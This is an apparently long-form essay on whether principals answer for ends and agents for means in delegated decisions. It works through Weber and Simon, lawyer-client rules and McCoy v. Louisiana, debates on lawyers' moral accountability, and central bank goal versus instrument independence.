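# Accountability for Means and Accountability for Ends in Delegated Decisions

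## What it means to answer for means and to answer for ends

Delegation, in which one party decides or acts on behalf of another, raises an old problem in moral and political philosophy. Both parties contribute to the result, so anyone who dislikes it has to know which of them to ask about it. A common solution is that whoever set the goal answers for it, and whoever pursued the goal answers for how well they did so. Civil servants, central bankers and soldiers have all worked under some version of this rule, which also comes up when people delegate decisions to software.

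Suppose a mother with £40,000 and an eight-year-old daughter hires an investment manager and tells him to invest the money for the girl's education. The mother is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf someone makes a decision. The manager is her *agent*, the one who decides or acts for her. An agent can also be an organisation or a computer system. The education is the *end*, the purpose of the investing, and buying shares or bonds is the *means*, what the manager does to achieve it. The education is also a *final end* if the mother wants it for its own sake, but if she wants it only so that her daughter will earn a good salary, it is a means to that salary.

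Most ends are also means to a further end. In *Administrative Behavior*, a study of organisations first published in 1947, Herbert Simon (1997) gives the example of a man walking to a mail box. He contracts his leg muscles to take a step, takes the step to reach the box, goes to the box to post a letter, and posts the letter to tell somebody something. So before anyone can divide responsibility between the mother and the manager, they need to know where in this chain of means and ends her orders stopped and his choices began.

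A year later the fund is down by a fifth and the mother wants to know why. The manager has to tell her, because he is accountable to her. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, defines *accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is often the principal, but a court or a professional association that never hired the manager can also call him to account.

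*Moral responsibility*, by contrast, means being a fit object of praise or blame for something, whether or not anyone is entitled to demand an account of it. Philosophers usually set two conditions, both of which go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over what happened, so that it came from choice rather than force or accident, and must have known what he was doing, or at least have been in a position to know. If a manager invests carefully and the portfolio falls in a crash that nobody could have foreseen, he is not to blame for the loss, but he still owes the mother an account of it. Conversely, if the mother had gambled the money away herself, her daughter might well blame her, but no one would have been entitled to see the books.

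Neither condition depends on who chose the goal. A manager who knows that his client wants the money for something vile, and who is free to turn the work down, has both the control and the knowledge. This makes it harder to excuse agents on the grounds that their principals chose the goal.

### The separation view

The view that principals should answer for ends and agents only for means is the *separation view*. As an argument it has four premises:

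1. In a delegated decision, people can tell the end apart from the means.
2. The principal chooses the end and the agent chooses the means.
3. Each party should answer for what it chose and not for what the other chose.
4. Anyone assessing the agent can take the end as settled and ask how well the means served it.

The first three premises imply that the principal should answer for the end and the agent only for the means. The fourth makes this conclusion usable, since there is little point in demanding an account of means that no one can assess.

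Dividing responsibility for ends and means is appealing because the mother may know nothing about bonds, and the manager has no business deciding whether her daughter ought to go to university. Simon makes the same case for governments. He argues that a legislature of laymen should control the administration's aims and leave its staff enough discretion to decide technical matters that the laymen are not competent to judge. In John Carver's model for governing boards, the board writes "Ends" policies about what the organisation is to achieve and for whom, and leaves the "Means" to the chief executive except for those it forbids.

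The agent answers to the principal, but the conclusion leaves open whom the principal answers to. A minister can answer to parliament, and parliament to voters. The mother answers to nobody in particular, so in her case "answering for the end" can only mean being morally responsible for it.

### Where the view comes from

Max Weber states the division in moral terms in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He places the civil servant's honour in carrying out a superior's order conscientiously, exactly as if he agreed with it. Even if the order seems wrong to him, he must do this once he has objected and the authority has insisted. The political leader's honour, by contrast, lies in an "exclusive personal responsibility for what he does", which he may neither reject nor pass to someone else. Weber thought the two characters so different that an official of high moral standing would make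 a poor politician, and he blamed Germany's troubles partly on officials who had ended up in leading positions.

Weber was describing how ministers and officials ought to behave, and he knew that power was not already divided this way. In Prussia a man could become minister of education without having attended a university, while the specialist under him had to pass an examination, and Weber concedes that the head of division was the more powerful of the two in routine matters. He was also writing about the honour that goes with an office. He does not claim in this contrast that an official who carries out a wicked order escapes blame for it, but premise 3 depends on something close to that claim.

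Woodrow Wilson had drawn a similar line in 1887, while still an academic. He argued that politics sets the tasks of administration, but that politicians should not meddle in how the offices do the work. Wilson's administrator has a will of his own in choosing means. Wilson wanted him to have large powers, because the public can only praise or blame an official who has enough discretion for the result to be plainly his. He compared this to a household, which has to trust the cook with the fires and the ovens. Wilson was protecting administration from party politicians, whereas Weber, as Overeem (2010) reads him in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, wanted to keep room for political leadership in a state that experts might otherwise run.

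American scholars attacked the division from the 1930s on, and several arguments in Overeem's history of the attack bear on premises 1 and 2. Luther Gulick argued in 1933 that circumstances compel any government employee with discretion to determine policy. He thought no one could tell from an act alone whether it was political or administrative, because that depends on the institutions and on what people are quarrelling about at the time. Paul Appleby went further in 1949. He observed that officials at every level use "policy" for whatever is decided at their own level and above, and "administration" for whatever they may leave to a lower level. An outside observer sees both in every decision. Appleby's account has the same structure as Simon's example of the walker, except that each link in the chain corresponds to a rank.

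Overeem points out that the critics had shifted the argument from *politics* to *policy* without saying so. The older writers had separated politics from administration, while Gulick and his successors showed that administrators make policy. Even Gulick kept the old separation as a division of labour that seemed to give better results, and Appleby still wanted administrators out of partisan fights. The correction is historically fair, but it does little to help the separation view, because a civil servant who stays out of party politics but decides what a policy is to achieve has still chosen an end.

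Bovens recounts an argument between Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich about what officials owe. For Finer, the civil servant's first commandment was "Subservience!", while Friedrich wanted officials to respond to needs that people commonly feel instead of to an arbitrary will. On Finer's view, an official can always answer a complaint about the goal by sending the complainant to the minister. But as Overeem describes, if officials claim to take their goals from politicians, and politicians claim to take theirs from public opinion, neither needs to take responsibility for the policy.

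Simon turned a division between offices into a division between kinds of statement. He called a judgement a *value judgement* in so far as it leads toward the choice of final goals, and a *factual judgement* in so far as it concerns how to carry out those goals. A decision rests on premises of both kinds. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, quotes Simon's rule for sorting them: values are "ought's, however certain" and facts are "is'es, however conjectural". The rule does not depend on how sure anyone feels, so the manager's guess about interest rates in ten years is a factual premise, and the mother's conviction that education matters is a value premise. According to *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), Simon first drew the distinction from logical positivism, which held that only logical and empirical statements can be true or false, and later put it in more general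 terms that do not depend on that school.

People often read Simon as giving the separation view its logic, and premise 1 does owe a good deal to him, but he was careful about premise 2. He writes that problems do not reach an administrator with the value elements and factual elements "neatly sorted". In his example of a city opening a new street, the relative cost and smoothness of each kind of pavement are factual questions, while how much speed to give up for safety is a question of value. Yet the design, the route and the financing each need answers of both kinds, whoever is deciding. Arresting criminals is even harder to classify, since the police treat it partly as an end in itself and partly as a way of protecting citizens. Distinguishing factual premises from value premises therefore does not imply separate groups of people to handle each.

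### Who decides the basis of assessment

Accountability for means requires a standard, and the separation view does not settle who chooses it. In *Accountability*, a paper on democratic theory, Waldron (2014) distinguishes two relations that are both called accountability.

In what Waldron calls *forensic accountability*, a tribunal assesses a person's conduct by a norm established beforehand. The classic case is a ruler on trial for crimes against his subjects. He is accountable to the law more than to any person, and the judges may not add new grounds for complaint during the trial. In *agent accountability*, someone acting for a principal owes her an account of what he has done in her name, and she decides on what basis to assess it. Waldron's example is an estate agent. The client may ask for a full account at any time, even if she trusts the agent completely and his work is faultless,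 because he is conducting her business. He must give the account in a form she can follow, rather than leave her to piece together what he did. If she is dissatisfied with what he did, she can dismiss him.

Waldron and Bovens disagree about the role of sanctions in accountability. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences is what separates accountability from merely giving information. Waldron holds that the duty to give an account exists even when no sanction is in question, and he rejects the objection, which he takes from the political scientist James Fearon, that this blurs accountability into moral responsibility. Their views are closer than they look, because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and Waldron's own definition gives the principal the power to sanction or replace the agent if she sees fit. They still disagree about whether an agent who cannot face any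 consequences can be accountable.

For the separation view, the more important difference is the one about standards. In a variant of the opening case, the mother is ill, so she puts the £40,000 into a trust and makes the manager its trustee. As settlor, she sets the terms, and the manager must act within them for the benefit of her daughter, the beneficiary. As Waldron describes the law of trusts, mother and daughter must go through a court to hold the manager to account, under fairly rigid conditions and on the terms the mother set at the start. Neither can simply demand an account and judge it as she likes. He therefore places trusteeship nearer to the forensic kind of accountability, even though the manager is still investing the same money for the same girl.

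Each arrangement has a drawback. Suppose the mother asked for growth, and the shares then fell by a third. The trustee can point to the terms of the trust. The hired manager has less protection, because his client may decide after the fact that she really cared about safety. But if growth was a foolish thing to ask for, the manager's client can change her mind and tell him so, while the trustee may have to keep following a bad instruction for ten years. A settled standard protects the agent from a principal who changes the goal afterward, but it also makes a bad goal harder to correct.

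The difference remains even when the principal gives instructions. Waldron observes that if a principal may judge her agent only by the instructions she gave, the relation starts to turn into the forensic kind. An agent who takes no instructions is still accountable. Edmund Burke claimed discretion over ends as well as means, and he answered to his voters for both. He told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament should not take orders from them. Three years later he sent them a long account of his votes and speeches on the American crisis, and in 1780 he accepted their verdict when they turned him out.

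Premise 2 also refers to "the principal" as if there were only one. Waldron and his wife may want different things from their estate agent, and until they agree, the agent cannot know whose standard to meet. A democracy has millions of principals. Waldron treats elections partly as a procedure for resolving such disagreements, but voters can agree to dismiss a government without agreeing on what it should have aimed at.

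### Judging by a fixed objective

Premise 4 describes *fixed-objective evaluation*, which means judging an agent by how well it did on a goal or measure set in advance. It applies the forensic model to performance.

The mother cares about two things, growth and safety. The manager has two funds to choose from, and he rates each on both from 0 to 10. To combine the ratings he needs an *objective function*, a formula that he then tries to make as large as possible. Let *w* be the weight on growth, somewhere between 0 and 1, so that safety gets the rest:

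score = *w* × growth + (1 − *w*) × safety

| | Growth | Safety | Score if *w* = 0.7 | Score if *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share fund | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Bond fund | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

With a weight of 0.7, the share fund scores higher and a manager who bought bonds did badly, but with a weight of 0.4, the bond fund scores higher and the same manager did well. The funds and their ratings are the same in both columns. The two scores are equal at *w* = 5/9, or about 0.56, so the judgment of the manager depends on whether the mother's priorities put the weight above or below that number.

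The formula cannot be used to find the right weight, because it needs a weight before it can rank the options. With a weight of 0.7, the share fund is best, so a manager working to 0.7 chose well by picking it. With a weight of 0.4, bonds are best, and a manager working to 0.4 chose well by picking them. Neither result gives a reason to prefer its weight. Someone could ask instead which weight best serves a wider objective, such as the daughter's welfare over her whole life. This follows Simon's advice that people whose aims conflict should stop treating them as ends in themselves and look for a more general end that both serve. The advice is good, but the wider objective is then taken as given, and nobody has assessed it. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, heads his chapter with a passage making the general point that reasoning about what to do begins only once someone has supplied values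 to achieve as well as facts about the world.

Facts still affect how much weight growth should get. If tuition fees double, the mother may rightly want more growth than before. John Dewey thought that people constantly revise their ends as they learn what the means will require of them. But a rise in fees affects the weight only because she cares about paying them, and a method that holds the goal constant doesn't allow for that revision.

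The method can still identify some bad choices when the weight is unknown. A third fund that rates 4 for growth and 2 for safety would be worse than both of the others on both counts, so no weight between 0 and 1 could justify buying it. The mother could complain about that purchase without having decided between growth and safety. Incompetent choices are often of this kind. The difficulty arises when each option is better at something, as in most serious disputes.

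If she never states a weight, the manager supplies one, whether he means to or not. Buying the share fund implies a weight on growth of at least 5/9, and buying the bond fund implies a weight of at most 5/9. Simon saw the same thing in a city recreation department that is supposed to promote health, give children good uses for their leisure and prevent delinquency. Its head may never have compared these aims, but if he spends the budget on athletics for adolescent boys, his programme implies a set of weights. Work that looks purely technical can thus contain *value-laden choices*, which depend on how someone weighs goods, harms or persons and which the facts therefore do not settle. *Science and values of administration* (1960) argues that an applied science of administration can be neutral only in the sense that people have made the goals explicit and agreed on their weights. Where they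 have not, an evaluator who calls the manager's choice efficient is using a weight of his own.

### Means that are part of the end

So far the end has been vague only about quantities. Premise 1 faces a deeper difficulty when it is unclear what the end is.

Some means cause their ends. Selling the bonds produces cash, and the cash pays the fees. The daughter's education would have been no worse if the manager had got the same cash in some other lawful way. Other things people do for the sake of an end are part of that end. Reading history with a good teacher is part of an education, so replacing it with something else changes what the girl gets. Philosophers call such things *constitutive means*. Aristotle's phrase for the subject of deliberation, roughly "what is toward the end", is loose enough to cover both kinds, but the English word "means" tends to suggest only the first.

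David Wiggins built on that observation in the 1970s, in an essay on Aristotle's account of practical reason. He argued that people often begin with only a vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying profession or an enjoyable holiday. They have to work out what would count as a satisfying profession for them, in their circumstances, and whether they could have it. Finding out what would cause it is seldom the problem. *Specification* is making a vague end definite by settling what would count as achieving it.

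Henry Richardson developed the idea into a general theory in the 1990s. In his account, people specify an aim or a rule by adding clauses about what, when, how or for whom, so that whatever satisfies the narrower version also satisfies the wider one. He also argued that people can do this well or badly. A good specification fits with their other commitments, and they can learn what they were after by working it out. If he is right, people can reason about ends, and an end need not be a bare preference that the principal hands over for the agent to execute.

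Suppose the daughter in the trust example is now eighteen and wants to spend the money on an apprenticeship with a boatbuilder. Under the terms of the trust, the money is for "education". The trustee can find out the price and the likely wages, but no amount of such information will settle whether boatbuilding counts, because that depends on what the mother's purpose amounts to. If he pays, he has specified her end as "learning a skilled occupation", and if he refuses, he has specified it as something more academic. This is a problem for Simon's scheme because the decision sits low in the hierarchy, where one expects implementation and factual judgement, yet it counts as a value judgement by Simon's own rule for telling an "ought" from an "is".

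A defender of the separation view could reasonably reply that the mother could have written better terms, such as "a university degree, or training for a recognised trade, begun before the age of twenty-five". Careful principals do this, and it leaves the trustee less to decide. But the problem remains, because "recognised trade" also needs specifying and the mother cannot foresee everything her daughter will want in ten years. Governments have even vaguer objectives, such as Simon's examples of "justice", "the general welfare" and "liberty".

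The defender might then give up premise 2 as a description of who does what, and keep the rest. Each party would answer for the ends it actually chose, including those it chose by making someone else's ends more specific. This version is more plausible, but it loses the main convenience of the original, because the agent's own job would now include choosing both ends and means, and someone would have to distinguish them in each decision.

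### Four questions for the cases

Each premise can fail separately, so it makes sense to test them one at a time against institutions that have tried to act on them.

The line between means and ends may be clear enough in some kinds of work to base a rule on, even if constitutive means and specification show that it often blurs.

The arithmetic shows that a fixed goal can be used to rank options, but not whether it can be used to judge performance. That also depends on what happens to the parts of the end that the chosen measure omits once people know their jobs depend on the measure.

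An agent who obeys may still be responsible for the principal's ends. Weber's official keeps his honour by obeying, but he controls what he does and may know what it is for. When the agent is a machine, some philosophers instead fear a *responsibility gap*, in which the machine causes a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

A person may be able to delegate the choice of ends as well as the choice of means. A mother who tells the manager to do whatever he thinks best with the money for her daughter lets him choose both. Perhaps he then answers for both, and she answers only for choosing him. Weber, however, held that political leaders cannot transfer their responsibility at all.

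## Lawyers and clients: who decides the aim of a defence

American lawyers work under a written version of the separation view. State courts adopt the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, with changes of their own. Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the *objectives* of the representation and to consult the client about the *means*. The rule explicitly leaves four decisions to the client: whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

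Not all four are decisions about ends. A defendant who wants an acquittal, and asks for a jury because he expects jurors to be kinder than a judge, is choosing a means, but the rule still leaves that choice to him. Alaska also lets the client decide whether to appeal, according to the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), and in the District of Columbia a statute can give government lawyers more authority than the rule would. The people who write these rules evidently do not think the word "objectives" is enough to settle which decisions belong to the client, so they also list decisions one by one.

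### What the comments concede

In its original official comment on this rule, the ABA admitted that a clear distinction between objectives and means "sometimes cannot be drawn". It gave the lawyer responsibility for technical and tactical issues, but wrote that the lawyer "should defer to the client" about expense and concern for third persons whom the case might harm. *§4.3 RPC 1.2*, a chapter of a legal treatise, traces both passages to that first version. Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation* still contains both. North Dakota Courts publish a comment that keeps the first passage but states only that deferring to the client about expense and third persons "is appropriate".

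The ABA has since dropped the admission. In the current wording, which the law firm Reed Smith reprints in *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), clients "normally defer" to their lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, and lawyers "usually defer" to clients on expense and effects on third persons. That last clause used to be an instruction to lawyers and now describes what they usually do. The comment leaves open who decides when the two disagree about means. They should look for a solution both can accept, and if that fails, the lawyer may withdraw over a fundamental disagreement or the client may dismiss the lawyer.

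Deleting the sentence did not make the line clearer. Suppose a father is fighting for custody, and his lawyer thinks it would help to cross-examine his thirteen-year-old daughter about her mother's drinking. How much it would help is a technical question, but under either version of the comment the lawyer would normally let the father decide whether he wants to win that way. A second expert witness might cost $20,000 and improve his chances slightly, and only he knows what else he needs the money for. Both are choices of means, but each affects something he values apart from winning. Herbert Simon's distinction between value judgements and factual judgements therefore describes the lawyer's deference better than the rule's distinction between ends and means.

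Third persons are an awkward case because the daughter is not the lawyer's client and her father's conscience may not protect her well. A client can usually restrain an aggressive lawyer, but the comments put some limits on the aggression a client can demand. Under Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct*, lawyers should reject requests for abusive tactics, and the ABA's comment on diligence adds that a lawyer need not use offensive tactics or press every advantage.

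### Robert McCoy's defence

In May 2008 someone shot dead the mother, stepfather and son of Robert McCoy's estranged wife in Bossier City, Louisiana. The prosecution sought the death penalty. McCoy pleaded not guilty. He said he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed the three when a drug deal went wrong. A court-appointed commission found him competent to stand trial. His parents hired a lawyer, Larry English, who came to think the evidence against McCoy was overwhelming.

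In a capital trial of this kind, the jury first decides on guilt and then, if it convicts, on the sentence. English planned to concede at the first stage that McCoy was the killer, so that the jury would trust him when he asked for mercy at the second. McCoy was furious and told him not to. Two days before the trial, McCoy tried to dismiss English, but the judge refused. English then told the jury that his client had "committed three murders", while McCoy took the stand to give his alibi. The jury convicted McCoy of first-degree murder and returned three death verdicts.

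Louisiana's highest court upheld the convictions because English had reasonably believed that the concession gave McCoy his best chance of staying alive. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). Howe (2018) points out in *Opinion analysis* that a defence lawyer may not go against the client's instructions on whether to concede guilt, even with a strategy that seems perfectly reasonable.

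The US Constitution's Sixth Amendment gives an accused person "the Assistance of Counsel for his defence". Writing for the majority, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg followed an earlier case in reasoning that an expert assistant is still an assistant. The lawyer manages the trial, including which arguments to make and when to object to evidence. But Ginsburg held that whether to insist on one's innocence is for the client to decide, like the plea and certain other decisions. She called these "choices about what the client's objectives in fact are". English had assumed that the objective was to avoid execution. McCoy might have cared more about avoiding the shame of admitting that he had killed members of his family, or he might have thought life in prison not worth living and preferred to gamble on an acquittal.

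Some invented numbers show why the gamble need not be a mistake. Say that conceding the killings gives a 40% chance of life in prison and a 60% chance of death, while contesting them gives a 1% chance of acquittal and otherwise death. Let acquittal be worth 1 to the client, death 0, and life in prison some amount *v* in between:

value of conceding = 0.4 × *v*

value of contesting = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

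Contesting is better whenever *v* is below 0.025, which means the client considers life in prison hardly better than death. English could estimate the probabilities far better than McCoy could, but he had learned nothing about McCoy's *v* from his career in criminal law.

This calculation leaves out the shame, because the shame does not depend on the verdict. A man who cannot bear to have his own lawyer call him the killer of his family loses what he wanted as soon as the lawyer does so, whatever the jury decides. Maintaining his innocence is part of his end, as reading history is part of an education.

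It is less clear that McCoy and English disagreed about ends in either of these ways. McCoy believed that the police were framing him, and the Court accepted that English never doubted that this belief was sincere. A man who believes this will probably think he has a better than 1% chance with the jury, in which case he and English disagreed at least partly about the facts. Under Ginsburg's rule, once a competent client has expressly said that his objective is to maintain his innocence, the lawyer has to abide by it, whatever the client's reasons. A trial judge can therefore apply the rule without working out what those reasons are. But the rule gives the same protection to a client who only wants to stay alive and has misjudged the odds as to one who would rather die than confess.

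### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that English had not admitted McCoy was guilty of the crime charged. First-degree murder in Louisiana requires a killing and a specific intent. English conceded the killing but argued that McCoy's mental state had kept him from forming the intent. If the jury had agreed, the crime would have been second-degree murder, and McCoy would have been spared the death penalty. Ginsburg answered in a footnote that Louisiana law did not allow evidence for this argument without an insanity plea. Alito replied that the Louisiana Supreme Court thought the jury could still have returned the lesser verdict.

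McCoy's new lawyer told the justices that English should have argued about intent and ignored the question of who fired the gun. Alito compared a speech in which the lawyer says only that his client lacked the intent with one in which he first admits that his client shot the victims. He found the practical difference "negligible", since the jury would infer the admission from the first speech. He is probably right about the verdict, but the difference is not negligible to a client who minds his own lawyer saying in open court that he shot the victims.

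Alito also doubted that English would have respected McCoy's autonomy much more by keeping quiet about the killings. The majority did give McCoy rather little control. He could tell his own story from the witness stand and forbid English to contradict it, but English could still focus on McCoy's mental state. Under this ruling, a client's control over the objective is closer to a veto than to a power to have the objective pursued.

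Other concessions are harder to classify. Alito imagined a man with several violent convictions who is charged with possessing a gun as a felon. The prosecution will settle for an agreed statement that he has a felony conviction, but if he insists on disputing his record on frivolous grounds, the jurors will hear about all of it. Alito asked whether the lawyer must go along. Ginsburg distinguished McCoy's case from strategic disputes over whether to concede one element of a crime, yet the killing is an element of murder. Alito thought the conflict so rare that the Court should have left it alone. The majority pointed to three state supreme courts that had faced it within twenty years, though Alito disputed two of them. The justices could recognise an end in the statement "I did not kill them" without having a test for identifying one in the next case.

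### When the client says nothing

Fourteen years earlier, Ginsburg had written the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), which every participating justice joined. There too, a lawyer in a capital case had told the jury that his client was the killer, and the Court held that the lack of the client's consent was not by itself a violation. Joe Elton Nixon had described to the police in detail how he kidnapped and killed his victim. His public defender, Corin, tried to negotiate a plea, but the prosecutors refused to recommend any sentence other than death. Corin then told Nixon several times that he meant to concede guilt and contest the sentence, and Nixon neither agreed nor objected.

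In *McCoy*, Ginsburg said that Corin had not overridden Nixon's aim for his defence, because Nixon "never asserted any such objective". The same concession can therefore be legitimate strategy for one client and a violation of another's constitutional rights. Nixon would not decide what his defence was for, so Corin did, like the investment manager whose client never says how much she cares about safety. The law accepts this if the lawyer has told the client about the plan and believes it is in the client's best interest. So the agent may choose the end when the principal will not, which premise 2 of the separation view does not allow for.

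### Bad work and the wrong objective

American courts judge complaints about a lawyer's competence by the standard the Supreme Court set in 1984 in *Strickland v. Washington*. David Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders and been sentenced to death. He complained that his lawyer had not looked for character witnesses or asked for a psychiatric examination before the sentencing hearing. The Court held that a defendant making such a complaint must prove both that the lawyer's work fell below "an objective standard of reasonableness" (U.S. Supreme Court, 2004, quoting *Strickland* in Nixon's case) and that there was *prejudice*, a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the errors. It found that Washington had proved neither.

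This is fixed-objective evaluation. The judges assume that the client wanted an acquittal or a lighter sentence, and they ask whether the lawyer pursued that aim competently and whether better work would have produced a better result. McCoy would very likely have lost on that test. Even the majority called English's view of the objective reasonable, and the evidence against McCoy was so strong that he could hardly have shown that a different speech would have changed the outcome.

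The U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the test because the issue was McCoy's autonomy, not English's competence. It classed the violation as *structural error*, which entitles a defendant to a new trial without having to show that the error affected the result. Ginsburg wrote that the violation was complete when the trial judge let English take over a decision that was McCoy's alone.

She gave two reasons for putting the error in this class. First, the right protects a defendant's freedom to choose how to defend his own liberty, rather than the accuracy of the verdict. Second, the effects of the concession would be impossible to measure, since it would almost certainly sway a jury. Only the first reason is about ends, because the difficulty of measurement would justify a new trial even if only the verdict mattered. Structural error also covers faults unrelated to the client's aims, such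 as wrongly closing a trial to the public, so the classification alone is weak evidence of how the law regards ends.

The first reason implies, however, that English would have wronged McCoy even if his plan had worked and the jury had spared McCoy's life. The wrong lay in serving an objective that McCoy had rejected, and achieving that objective cannot cancel it. Likewise, if the mother forbids tobacco shares and her manager buys them anyway, he has wronged her even if he doubles her money. An assessor who takes the end as settled, as premise 4 allows, can assess English's methods fairly and never notice that he was pursuing the wrong end.

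Alito objected that the principle meant Louisiana would have to retry a triple murder case, even though the majority did not claim that English's strategy had caused an injustice. He thought it very unlikely that a new lawyer would argue the conspiracy either.

### Whether lawyers answer for their clients' aims

If the client chooses the objective, the lawyer may seem to share none of the blame for it. Rule 1.2(b) appears to support this view, since it provides that representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's political, economic, social or moral views or activities. The official comment gives the practical reason that people who are poor or unpopular should still be able to find a lawyer.

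A lawyer who does not endorse a client's aims can still bear some responsibility for them. A printer who produces leaflets for a party he despises does not endorse the party, but he has helped it, and someone might fairly ask him why. Lawyers are also accountable for some of their clients' ends under the Model Rules, since Rule 1.2(d) forbids them to assist conduct they know to be criminal or fraudulent. The rule does not cover aims that are lawful but wrong. In a familiar example, a poor man borrows money from a worker and later grows rich. When the worker finally sues, the rich man instructs his lawyer to plead that the time limit for recovering the debt has passed. The plea is legal, and it prevents the worker from getting his money back.

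In 1978 the legal scholar Murray Schwartz named the view that would clear this lawyer the *principle of nonaccountability*. It holds that an advocate who does his utmost for a client within the rules of the profession is not legally, professionally or morally accountable for the means he uses or the ends he achieves. This goes further than the separation view, which still holds the agent accountable for means. Schwartz applied the principle only to advocates, whose work an opponent and a judge can check, and not to lawyers who negotiate or give advice. He also did not think it covered everything an advocate does. Wendel quotes the legal ethicists Monroe Freedman and Abbe Smith, who credit Schwartz with concluding that a lawyer can be morally accountable for accepting an immoral cause.

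Two years before Schwartz, Charles Fried of Harvard opened an article by asking "Can a good lawyer be a good person?", a question Gillers (1986) later adapted. Fried answered yes. He argued that ordinary morality lets people favour their friends and families over strangers who may need help more, and that a lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose, who takes on the client's interests in dealings with the law. A person who cannot understand the law cannot use the freedom it leaves him, so helping him to use it respects his autonomy, even when he uses it badly. Fried held that a lawyer who lies or humiliates a witness personally does wrong. But when a lawyer pleads the time limit against the worker, Fried would blame the injustice on the legal system that created the limit.

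David Luban, a philosopher of law, attacked this defence in the 1980s, most fully in his book *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). He and other critics replied that friendship is a weak model, since clients buy a lawyer's loyalty, and even a real friend should not help you cheat a third person. Luban's main argument is that a lawyer who says "I was only doing my job" relies on a chain of justifications: the act is part of the duty, the duty is part of the role, the role is necessary to the adversary system, and the adversary system is good. The excuse can therefore be no stronger than the case for the adversary system. Luban examined the usual claims for the system, such as that it uncovers the truth or protects people's rights, and concluded that outside criminal cases it is at best no worse than the alternatives. He argued that this justification is too weak to outweigh a serious wrong to somebody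 else. He made an exception for criminal defence, where an individual faces the power of the state, so English would have had much less to answer for than the rich debtor's lawyer.

Stephen Pepper replied for the other side in 1986, arguing that most people cannot use the law without a lawyer, so if lawyers turn down lawful aims they dislike, they will be deciding by private conscience who gets to use it. Luban answered that the law has never been the only check on bad behaviour. People routinely refuse to help each other with lawful but shabby projects, and he saw no reason why lawyers should be the only group not allowed to.

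Later defenders put more weight on moral disagreement. According to the legal scholar William Simon (2015), recent theorists such as Bradley Wendel, Tim Dare and Daniel Markovits argue that because people hold many different moral views, society needs law to settle what people may do, and a lawyer who acts on his own idea of justice unsettles it again. Simon objects that this subordinates justice to social order. The argument also does not fully justify the rich debtor's lawyer, because the law has settled only that a court will not enforce the old debt, not whether a decent person would take advantage of that or help someone else to.

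These defences give reasons why helping a client may be right, but none shows that the lawyer fails to meet the usual conditions of moral responsibility, which are control over his part in the client's plan and knowledge of what it is for. Fried's lawyer and Pepper's lawyer can each answer the worker who asks how they could help the client, and by answering, they accept that the question is fair.

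For that reason, the more plausible views hold lawyers responsible for the decision to take a case. *Accountability, Conscience, and Dissent in the Legal Profession*, a book extract published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, proposes to discard the principle of nonaccountability and hold lawyers accountable to others for the clients they represent. In one of its cases, junior lawyers objected when their firm agreed to represent Credit Suisse in the litigation over Swiss banks' treatment of Holocaust victims' assets. The bank's objectives troubled them, though they did not suggest that the firm would break any professional rule. The firm was free to turn the work down. English had less freedom close to the trial. Two days before it began, he asked to be relieved if McCoy found another lawyer, and the judge ordered him to stay.

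## Central banks: a goal set by law, instruments left to the bank

The separation view is clearer in central banking than in the rules for American lawyers, which leave people arguing over what counts as an objective. A government can write the goal down as a number, such as 2% inflation, and leave the bank to reach it. A central bank manages a country's money, mostly by setting a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Firms also produce less and employ fewer people for a while, and the 2% target does not specify how much lost output and employment the bank should accept.

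### Two kinds of independence

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Debelle and Fischer distinguished two freedoms that people had been calling "independence". A bank with *goal independence* may set the final goals of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady prices matter less than steady output. A bank with *instrument independence* may choose the means of reaching its goals. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, since its contract with the government stated its goals precisely and the bank chose how to reach them. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind, though its staff would still have to make some technical decisions about how to hit that rate.

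Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have only instrument independence. The usual argument for any independence is that a government has a reason to break a promise of low inflation. Once workers have agreed to wages based on that promise, a little extra inflation makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people. But workers expect this and ask for higher wages at the start, so the country ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs.

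In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Debelle and Fischer pointed out that his argument also implies a central bank can be too independent, because a banker who cares only about inflation will do too little about recessions. They used "independent" in an odd sense common among researchers at the time, in which a bank is more independent the more exclusively the law commits it to stable prices.

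Admirers of central bank independence took Germany's Bundesbank as their model. In the early 1980s it cut inflation by about 6 percentage points, and Germany lost a cumulative total of about 21% of a year's output as a result. The United States cut inflation by almost 9 points in the same period and lost about 16%. Germany therefore lost about twice as much output per point, even though the Bundesbank's reputation for toughness should have reduced the loss. Debelle and Fischer concluded that a bank shielded from political pressure should not decide on its own how much output to trade for lower inflation.

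Their statistical evidence was weaker. Across 17 industrialised countries, inflation was lower where the law told the bank to pursue monetary stability and where the bank controlled its instruments, while the rules for appointing its board made no significant difference. But in the regression that included all three features, the standard error on the legal goal was nearly as large as the estimated effect. They also could not find the trade-off between steady prices and steady output when they compared countries, and relied on theory and the contrast between Germany and the United States to argue that it exists for first-rate central banks.

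### A numerical target and a dual mandate

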